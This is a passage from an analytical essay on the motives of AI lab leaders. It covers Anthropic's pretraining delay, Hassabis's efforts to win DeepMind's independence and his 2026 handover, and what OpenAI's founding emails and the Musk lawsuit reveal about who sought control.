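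Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had just paused training of its most advanced models, and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Anthropic's reply answers the charge that it began supporting regulation only when its share sale was near, but not Rolfes's charge, since a company could seek regulation for years to keep out competitors. OpenAI's reply is better because it cites an action. But the pause followed embarrassing incidents with OpenAI's own agents, and a company in that position might have paused only because it feared lawsuits.

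The share-sale theory fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Two days after Amodei's essay, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that Anthropic was pursuing a listing at a valuation of $2 trillion, while Altman considered a listing "ill-advised". *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (Hindustan Times) cites other sceptics, who suspected that both companies had financial reasons to wait before going public. If warnings are suspicious whether or not a company is selling shares, the share sale can't be the reason for the suspicion.

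Similar doubts apply to the other leaders. A speed limit on all labs would help any lab that needed time to catch up, which could explain why Musk supported one while xAI was still expanding. Zuckerberg may sincerely prefer competition to coordination, but his company would have to obey the limit.

A lab leader gives up very little by calling for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so his essay deserves about as much weight as a declaration of scientific purpose as evidence of his motives. A lab's actions when its rivals haven't agreed to slow down are more informative.

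In November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a need for better security and alignment, not to any incident. It also reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that smaller research runs continued. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He had not made the delay depend on his rivals, and by his own estimate it reduced Anthropic's lead.

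The essay came out eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The offering raised $81.3 billion. A sceptical blogger at Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout. He concedes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so he believes it did delay something. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the news. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they didn't treat it as a disaster.

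Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Such a record would be unsurprising for a company whose leader had mixed motives.

We could learn more from the details of the rules that leaders support. A leader who wants regulation to keep out competitors should like rules with a high fixed cost, which a trillion-dollar company can pay and a small rival can't. He should dislike rules that hold back only the most advanced models, because those restrict the leading labs most. He should also want to choose his own inspectors. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, told the Associated Press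 that the companies were promising to pick evaluators themselves rather than asking for more oversight from the centre. By November Amodei was proposing a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and a regulator could forbid a release. If he keeps supporting such a law when Congress writes a version that hurts Anthropic more than its competitors, the theory that he wants regulation to keep them out will look much weaker. The same would be true of Altman and OpenAI.

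Amodei has also said that Anthropic will extend its delay if security isn't good enough by January. Suppose a rival has released a better model by then, and outside evaluators with full access confirm that Anthropic still hasn't started training. A leader who mainly wanted to win would find that very hard to accept.

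## What does the history of DeepMind show?

If any leader of a frontier lab is driven mainly by science, it is probably Hassabis. He took up AGI long before it was fashionable, and he still talks about it as a way to understand the universe. He also tried for years to free DeepMind from Google, then stopped running DeepMind in August 2026, and both decisions bear directly on how much he cares about control.

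### Einstein and Ender

Mallaby (2026) argues in *The Infinity Machine* that Hassabis wants enlightenment, not money or power. Mallaby seems to be right about money. Hassabis turned down a seven-figure offer before he was 18. In a Reuters investigation carried by bdnews24 (2025), former staff said that he called himself a scientist first and an entrepreneur second, and that he kept going to university lectures after founding DeepMind, often with employees. DeepMind also spent several years on a system for trading in financial markets, a project that began with talks with the asset manager BlackRock. The system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but Hassabis was focused on other things and the project quietly ended.

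Hassabis is curious about very large questions. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026) discusses one that he says has always fascinated him: what an ordinary computer can and can't model, and what the answer would tell us about the nature of reality. Wondering about this doesn't require authority over other people.

People who worked with him say he also wanted credit. Three of them told Reuters that he made winning a Nobel Prize one of DeepMind's business objectives, and he told staff to look for problems big enough to earn one. Google replied that a Nobel had never been "an end in itself". According to millicosm's *Book Review*, Geoffrey Hinton called him the most competitive person he had ever met. Millicosm sees three sides of him in Mallaby's book, as a competitor, a scientist and a visionary with a mission to help everyone.

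The visionary is the one who might want power. While working on his doctorate in neuroscience, Hassabis read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a small boy of genius whom adults send to a space station to save humanity, and he felt that someone had finally written a book about him. tianpan.co (2026), a blog that summarizes the biography, calls this anecdote half charming and half alarming. One reviewer of the book thinks Hassabis is making a mistake by trying to be both Einstein and Ender, since being Ender is a full-time job. The two ambitions also need different things from the world. Somebody who wants to understand reality as Einstein did could learn a great deal from an AGI that a rival built, but there is no part for Ender in a story where someone else saves humanity. (In the novel the adults trick Ender into fighting a real war that he takes for training, so he has the responsibility without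 the control. Hassabis presumably had the genius in mind.)

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis. That gave him material no other writer has, but his portrait also relies heavily on Hassabis's account of himself. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) criticises Mallaby for letting no awkward doubts spoil his hero's journey. It cites one sceptic in the book, DeepMind's third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, who was dismayed at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division and competes with his old friend. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, gave Mallaby the kinder view that Hassabis sincerely hates the idea of manipulating people but has too much charisma to avoid it. If Silver is right, Hassabis has the sort of power Dahl described, which a person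 can have without wanting it.

### Selling the company for compute

DeepMind started with $1.85 million from Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, which took a quarter of the company, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). It had no product, and its ten-year plan to build a program with the thinking power of a rodent was hard to sell to investors. Thiel lost interest in investing more as the costs rose.

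Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising. He was not keen to join Google either, but Google could credibly promise enough compute. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down because he thought Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, who already owned some of DeepMind, tried to buy the rest and failed. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million. Even at this lower price, Hassabis's 21 per cent stake was worth roughly $137 million.

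In a documentary ten years later, Hassabis praised the sale for letting DeepMind stay in London and "not deal with products, do pure research", which is what a scientist would want from a buyer. But the founders also got Google to agree that nobody would use their technology for weapons or surveillance, and that a board would oversee its ethics and safety. These conditions would have mattered less to a pure scientist. They suggest that Hassabis was willing to give up ownership of DeepMind but wanted a say in how its discoveries were used.

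### The safety board

The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best AI researchers into a single team that would work in seclusion until it built a safe AGI. He sometimes imagined this as a mixture of the space station in *Ender's Game* and the Manhattan Project. Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans, and by December both were backing OpenAI, a new lab with the same goal. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him. The board never became a real check on DeepMind or Google.

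Hassabis had a respectable reason to be angry about OpenAI's founding. If more labs make everyone hurry, as in the race models, a second lab made AGI more dangerous than it would have been with a single careful team. But someone who only wanted to know how intelligence works should have been at least a little pleased to have another group of excellent researchers to learn from, especially one that promised to publish. His anger makes more sense if he cared about safety, being first, or both.

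Hassabis's plan for a single team to build AGI also shows why scientific motives are hard to tell apart from the pursuit of power. A single team can take its time, but its leader has no rivals, and the public has no alternative if the leader is wrong. Critics could dislike the plan without thinking Hassabis wicked. Musk's fear of what Hassabis would do with AGI was one reason OpenAI was founded.

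### Project Mario

In 2015, Google reorganised itself under a parent company, Alphabet. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as Google's self-driving-car unit, Waymo, soon did. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's finance chief, and other executives refused. They said AI was too strategically important to let go, and that Waymo would have many customers while DeepMind had only Google.

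Hassabis kept trying, and at a retreat in Scotland in 2017 he and DeepMind's other leaders told staff that they planned to break away from Google. Mallaby recounts the campaign, which was called Project Mario. Under the plan, DeepMind would have a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Its leaders planned to raise $5 billion, of which Hoffman pledged $1 billion. At one stage the two sides had agreed on $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years. The deal then collapsed, and in spring 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks.

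The most informative detail is the proposed board of nine, on which neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won a dispute without the votes of two of the three independents. If each independent were equally likely to side with either, DeepMind would have won half its disputes with Alphabet, whereas Alphabet as sole owner could win them all. Hassabis was therefore asking for much more power than he had, but much less than the majority Musk demanded at OpenAI in the same year. The independents might not have been neutral, though, because they would have depended on DeepMind's scientists to explain what its models could do, and Hassabis is very persuasive.

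He also seems to have been willing to give up resources for independence. DeepMind spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's money on operating expenses in the five years to 2024, or about $1.9 billion a year. At that rate, $15 billion would have lasted less than eight years and $5 billion less than three. Nobody in 2017 could have known these later costs, but a lab that left Google would clearly have found it harder to get compute than one that stayed.

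### What he wanted from independence

By 2017 Hassabis already had two of the things offered in the counterfactual test, access to knowledge and credit for it. Google paid for his research and mostly left him alone to do it, and AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol had made him famous. But he couldn't refuse Google anything important. So in trying to leave, he seems to have been choosing control. Curiosity alone doesn't explain the attempt very well, unless he expected Google to interfere with the research later.

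The generous reading is that he wanted control as a means to an end. Several people told Reuters he believed that only a DeepMind free from Google's profit motive could ensure AI was developed responsibly. The makeup of the proposed board supports their account, since someone who wanted power for its own sake is unlikely to have offered six of the nine seats to other people. Few founders propose limits on their own power, but his plan would have limited his as well as Google's.

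The other reading is that Hassabis trusted himself and very few others. Reuters concluded that his "desire for control" had at times hurt Google's profits, and some people who know him said he wanted independence because he believed he was the scientist best able to develop AI safely. His response to an offer from OpenAI fits this reading. Around 2019, an OpenAI executive proposed over dinner that whichever lab got close to AGI should tell the other, and that the two teams should then work together, but Hassabis preferred to continue alone. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI made the proposal to keep either lab from cutting corners on safety.

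A leader who mainly wanted to understand intelligence had a lot to gain from that offer, because it promised that he would see the answer even if he lost the race. The offer should also have tempted someone who mainly wanted safety. Hassabis did have reasons to be wary, since neither lab could have enforced a promise made over dinner and OpenAI's backers had already used one of his invitations against him. Still, I find the refusal harder to reconcile with pure curiosity than anything in Project Mario.

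When the talks with Google over DeepMind's independence failed, Hassabis stayed, which suggests that the research mattered more to him than independence. But this evidence is limited, because someone who wanted to win the AI race would also have stayed. Google owned DeepMind's models and patents, so leaving would have meant starting again several years behind.

### Running Google's race

Hassabis gained more authority at Google because of a competitor's success. When ChatGPT took off in late 2022, he reacted by saying "This is war," according to a TBPN Digest (2026) summary of an interview with his biographer, Mallaby. Google then merged its two AI groups and put him in charge of both, TIME reported. Hassabis, a scientist who had been glad not to deal with products, was soon responsible for Google's most important one.

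Under Hassabis, Google released Gemini 3, which beat every rival in late 2025 and sent OpenAI into a "code red", according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). By the following summer Google had fallen behind again. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates, and three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding. One engineer described months of 60-hour weeks. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Dan Shipper, who thought Hassabis cared more about other research, such as models that learn how the physical world behaves, even if it did less for Google's competitive position. If Shipper is right, Hassabis put science ahead of winning and Google fell behind as a result. But this is an outsider's guess, and one of the engineers who spoke to Nolan gave a less flattering explanation,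 that Google was focused on protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat.

### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US defence department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider because they feared the military would use the models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly called the restrictions in the contract "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who helped prove the theorem on power-seeking and was by then on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after months of arguing against the deal inside the company.

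Some London staff had begun trying to unionise in May, the first formal attempt at a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a British conciliation service. The drive goes back to February 2025, when Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis signed the blog post announcing the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

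The condition he had obtained in 2014 was gone, and he had helped explain why. Perhaps he changed his mind as the world became more dangerous, as the post implied. Or perhaps he could no longer hold Google to the old promise and chose to keep his influence over other things. Under Project Mario's board, Alphabet would have needed two independent votes to make such a decision for DeepMind. His fear of what Google might do with the technology looks better founded now than it may have in 2017, which suggests that a scientist can want control over how people use a discovery for reasons other than vanity.

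### The handover

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day. Hassabis wrote that with AGI so close he wanted to be free to think about the larger questions and "help influence what is to come". He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic, his drug-discovery company. Pichai said they had long been discussing such a role, and that Hassabis already spent much of his time on matters outside the company. Both wrote about the change as if it were a promotion. The journalist Martin Peers also saw it that way, writing in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Google had "elevated" Hassabis. He linked the changes to the question of who will succeed Pichai.

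Many of his staff saw the change differently, and three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google gave him the title of senior vice president and abolished the post of DeepMind chief executive, so DeepMind lost some of its separate identity along with its founder. One engineer called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Some wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave altogether. Google denied that power was shifting and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom, and that Hassabis would stay in London.

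One of the engineers said that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while, and earlier events partly support this. In June 2025, Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, and moved him to California, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Kavukcuoglu still reported to Hassabis as DeepMind's chief technology officer. In his farewell, Hassabis said that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his team, "as they have been for a while". An engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini, though Google says he was often there. Hassabis may have gradually lost control of Gemini, or he may never have wanted much to do with it.

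### Jeff Dean leaves

Minutes after the announcement, news broke that Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist and a Google employee for 27 years, was leaving to start a company called Discovery Loop. Google said the two moves were unrelated. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, also well-known researchers, went with him. The company, a public benefit corporation, aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Dean told The New York Times that it might make decisions that weren't in its purest financial interest, which is harder for a listed company like Google.

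Dean thus got much of what Hassabis had wanted in 2017, a research company with a public purpose and some distance from shareholders, but he had to leave the models behind to get it. He still depends on Google for part of his funding and computing, since it is a founding investor and will supply cloud computing, but he can choose what to work on without asking Pichai. His choice fits a scientific motive well, but it would also fit a desire to have his own company after 27 years at someone else's.

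Shane Legg's career shows that a researcher can pursue AGI for sixteen years without running a large organization. He founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman but never became its chief executive. He now leads technical work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind as its chief AGI scientist.

### Did he give anything up?

On a generous reading of the handover, Hassabis faced a choice much like the one in the test and chose knowledge over control. He gave up command of several thousand people and one of the world's leading models, and kept a scientific title, an advisory role and a drug discovery laboratory. LeCun did something similar at Meta, which most people would take as a sign that he cared more about science than about management.

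On the sceptical reading he had little left to give up. If Pichai had already decided to replace him, a man who loved power would have accepted the chairmanship too, because the alternative was to have nothing. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose, as with the controlling stake, that 30 per cent of science-driven leaders would step down freely but only 10 per cent of control-driven ones, and that there was an even chance that Google would have moved him whatever he wanted. The chance of seeing him step down is then

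0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65

if he is driven by science, and

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

if he is driven by control. Starting from even odds, the handover raises our confidence that he is driven by science to only 54 per cent. If we knew that he had chosen freely, it would be 75.

Both readings assume that the new job carries less power, which may be wrong. Hassabis said he wanted to influence what is to come, not that he was going back to research. His conduct since August has been more like a statesman's than a laboratory scientist's, though he has also said he wants to apply AGI to physics first. In October he told The Wall Street Journal, in a profile that Mint ran as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, that he now expected AGI within two to three years, and that winning meant "helping humanity steward AGI into the world safely and securely". The Free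 Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) adds that he opposed writing rules too early, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and that he had warned a summit in Dublin of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. If he succeeds Pichai one day, his change of job in August 2026 will look like a step towards power.

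Hassabis has imagined a purely scientific life. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Mallaby says he quietly fantasizes about retiring to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Einstein spent his last two decades, but is too competitive to leave the AI race. With a Nobel Prize, he could probably go now. But he would lose access to Google's chips, so even someone who cared only about knowledge might stay until he had used AI to answer a few more of his questions.

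## What do OpenAI's internal records show?

Most of what outsiders know about Hassabis's motives comes from interviews, often given years after the events. OpenAI's founders left better evidence in the emails, text messages and private notes they wrote in the company's first years. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, and the two sides have since published many of these records. Musk's lawyers picked passages that make OpenAI's leaders look greedy or deceitful, while OpenAI picked passages that make Musk look determined to be in charge. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, puts emails from both sides in date order.

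### A counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit.

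A month later Altman proposed a five-person board made up of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to everything. Altman also said that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on the board. He has done both jobs since 2019, except for a few months after the board dismissed him in 2023.

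These emails are about who should get AGI first and who should decide what happens to it, and neither man mentions curiosity. But Altman was writing to a possible donor who was known to fear AI, so he had reason to stress the danger.

In December Altman wrote in a draft public announcement that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". The board he and Musk had planned in November had five seats, for the two of them, Sutskever and two outsiders. The founders meant to share the benefits of AGI far more widely than the decisions about it. This wasn't hypocrisy, because every charity needs a board.

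The founders also had private reservations about openness. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that the "Open" in OpenAI meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment purposes. Musk replied "Yup". Two months later Brockman drafted an answer for Wired magazine saying that OpenAI might not always release its research immediately. The founders were therefore willing to admit the reservation in public, though the draft didn't mention recruitment.

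That February, Brockman had asked Musk how much to pay new researchers. Musk told him to go higher, because DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Hassabis, who led DeepMind, would presumably describe it differently. In April, replying to a reporter's question that an aide had forwarded, Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control the power of AI.

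### Musk's terms

Seventeen months later, Musk himself was asking for control of OpenAI. Sutskever had concluded that the research needed far more compute. By the summer of 2017, he, Brockman and Musk agreed that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. They then had to decide who would run the new company.

Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, reported in August that Sutskever and Brockman had one firm condition, that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. She said they could accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

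In September Musk described the board he wanted. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. The board would grow to 12 members, or more probably 16, and his four seats would then give him a quarter of the votes on a board of 16. He thought that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them, "we should probably lose".

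Musk's rules for adding directors made this promise weaker than it sounds. A new director needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked every new director and kept his majority. Musk may have intended to give up control, but the rules would have let him change his mind.

In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI claims Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past. It also claims he surprised his partners, when they discussed succession, by talking about his children controlling AGI. These are one litigant's recollections of another, so Musk's own email about the board is better evidence of what he wanted.

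### The email of 20 September 2017

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. But on 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", signed for himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He wrote that Musk had said he didn't want such control, but that the negotiation had shown them it was extremely important to him. As an example, Sutskever recalled that Musk had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying he hated the job.

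This resembles the choice between knowledge and control in the three offers. Someone who dislikes running a company but insists on the title presumably wants the authority that comes with it. Musk may have wanted that authority to keep AGI safe, as his fear of DeepMind would suggest, or because he expected to supply much of the money.

Sutskever feared that Musk would keep absolute control once the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary", but he didn't accuse Musk of lying about his intentions. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which they all worried Hassabis could create. He argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could build one that wouldn't. This objection would hold even if Musk's motives were excellent.

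Sutskever then addressed Altman, praising him for standing his ground on the long-term control of AGI when Sutskever and Brockman had been ready to ignore it. But the two hadn't been able to fully trust Altman's judgement, because they didn't understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise. They didn't see why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how AGI connected to his political goals.

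Sutskever also criticized himself and Brockman. He wrote that they had let the thought of making money in two or three years drive their decisions, and had told themselves that they didn't need to worry about control because their shares were good enough.

Musk replied nine minutes later. He said he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until Sutskever and Brockman made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. Altman replied only that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Neither man answered the questions about motive, at least in the published emails. Two days later Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, had found their behaviour childish at times, and wanted ten days away to think.

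When OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024, it quoted the warning to Musk in its commentary but did not mention the questions to Altman. Those questions appear only in the full email, which it printed below the commentary.

OpenAI stayed a non-profit for the time being. In January 2018 Musk told the others that they were on a path to certain failure against Google, and pressed them to join Tesla, his car company. They refused, and he resigned in February. By March, Altman was working on a way for a few large companies to invest in return for a capped profit. In 2019 OpenAI adopted such a structure, controlled by the non-profit, and Altman became chief executive.

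### Brockman's notes

Brockman kept private notes during these months, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit. In September 2017 he wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Fortune (2026) called the notes the most damaging piece of evidence for Musk's claim that OpenAI had deceived him.

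In November, after talks with Musk about the non-profit's future, Brockman wrote that OpenAI's leaders couldn't say they were committed to the non-profit, because if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him.

Musk's lawyers presented these lines as a confession. OpenAI responded by publishing more of the entry. OpenAI says Musk had demanded that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the non-profit on his terms, and Brockman was explaining to himself why it would be dishonest to accept and then change course. They never accepted, so in OpenAI's view nobody lied. The longer extract makes this reading more plausible, but it also contains lines that help Musk. For example, Brockman admits that "the true answer is that we want him out", and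 predicts that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest with him in the end about still wanting a for-profit company.

Brockman didn't expect a jury to read his notes, so his worry in them about telling a lie probably shows that he has a conscience. For the same reason, his question about a billion dollars is much better evidence that he was interested in money than a public speech would be that he wasn't. He seems to have wanted money, independence from Musk and a successful AGI project at the same time.

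### The trial

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from Brockman's notes in January 2026, when she sent Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to a jury. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) lists fraud and breach of charitable trust among the claims she allowed. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, also wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

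The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI. As a defendant, he had a strong interest in saying this, but Zilis's August 2017 message to Musk, which she wrote as Musk's own go-between, supports his claim for at least Sutskever and Brockman.

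*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman told the court his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he hadn't kept the $1 billion he had once said would be enough and given the other $29 billion to the non-profit. Brockman answered that the non-profit now held more than $150 billion of OpenAI's equity, which he and his colleagues had built through hard work. His answer shows that the non-profit benefited from the company, but it doesn't explain why he needed the other $29 billion.

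On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* stresses that the jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at a charity's expense.

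Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports both reactions and that Musk's xAI has taken a separate trade secrets case against OpenAI to the same court. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal over the deadline would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on what she called a substantial amount of evidence.

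### What the private papers add

The emails show that OpenAI's founders feared one another's power before they were competitors. When Sutskever warned Musk about a dictatorship, he still hoped to work with him and badly needed his money. He had nothing obvious to gain from the warning and lost the funding within minutes, which is evidence that he meant it.

The founders also saw their good reputation as useful. In a September 2017 call, Musk said that as they moved away from the non-profit they had to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Brockman wrote to him in January 2018 that the moral high ground was "our biggest tool", and that to keep it they should try their best to remain a non-profit. In the same message he wrote that it didn't matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. He seems to have both believed in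 the mission and valued its usefulness to OpenAI, so the company's public statements of purpose can be both sincere and strategic.

The emails are mostly about shares and board seats, but that doesn't mean nobody at OpenAI cared about science. Lawyers in a dispute over money and control look for documents about money and control. The emails still contain some enthusiasm for the research. In one progress report, Sutskever called self-play, in which AI programs improve by competing against each other, "magical".

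Altman's motives are the least clear, partly because his published emails are short and practical. In Brockman's notes of a November 2017 meeting, Altman says he would prefer to keep Musk involved, and that he cares much less about his own views than about making Brockman and Sutskever happy. He might have said this to keep the peace, or because he needed the two best engineers on his side.

### Five days in November

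In June 2023 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Altman why anyone should trust him. He replied that they shouldn't, that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him. On 17 November the board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Six years after asking what Altman wanted, Sutskever had decided that Altman shouldn't be in charge of AGI, and he was one of the four directors who voted to remove him. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had prepared a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever conceded that he had not checked some of it with the other people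 involved.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Many employees admired Altman, but they also had money at stake, because a planned sale would have let them sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

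Altman had no shares in OpenAI, and the board had full legal authority to dismiss him, yet he kept his job because almost everyone else would have left with him. His lack of equity is therefore much weaker evidence that he doesn't want control. But his support doesn't show that he wants it, since a popular scientist with no interest in power might have had the same support.

The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for the new board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety or finances, and Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI never published the full report. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted against Altman, said he had withheld information for years and that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, pointed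 to the review and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter. Altman had earlier apologised for how he handled a dispute with Toner, saying he should have shown more grace.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence. He has been its chief executive since 2025.

### A new structure

At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. Former employees, charities and Musk objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company announced that the non-profit would keep control.

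The restructuring took effect that October. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and the old limits on investors' profits ended. The attorneys general also obtained a promise that a foundation safety committee could halt a model's release. Altman again received no shares.

OpenAI says the arrangement gives it access to capital and makes the foundation one of the richest charities ever. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the foundation would overrule the company, since nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The critics have a point, because the 2023 board also had legal power and couldn't use it. But the non-profit kept formal control only because public officials could refuse their approval, and this time OpenAI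 gave way to them.

### The ring of power

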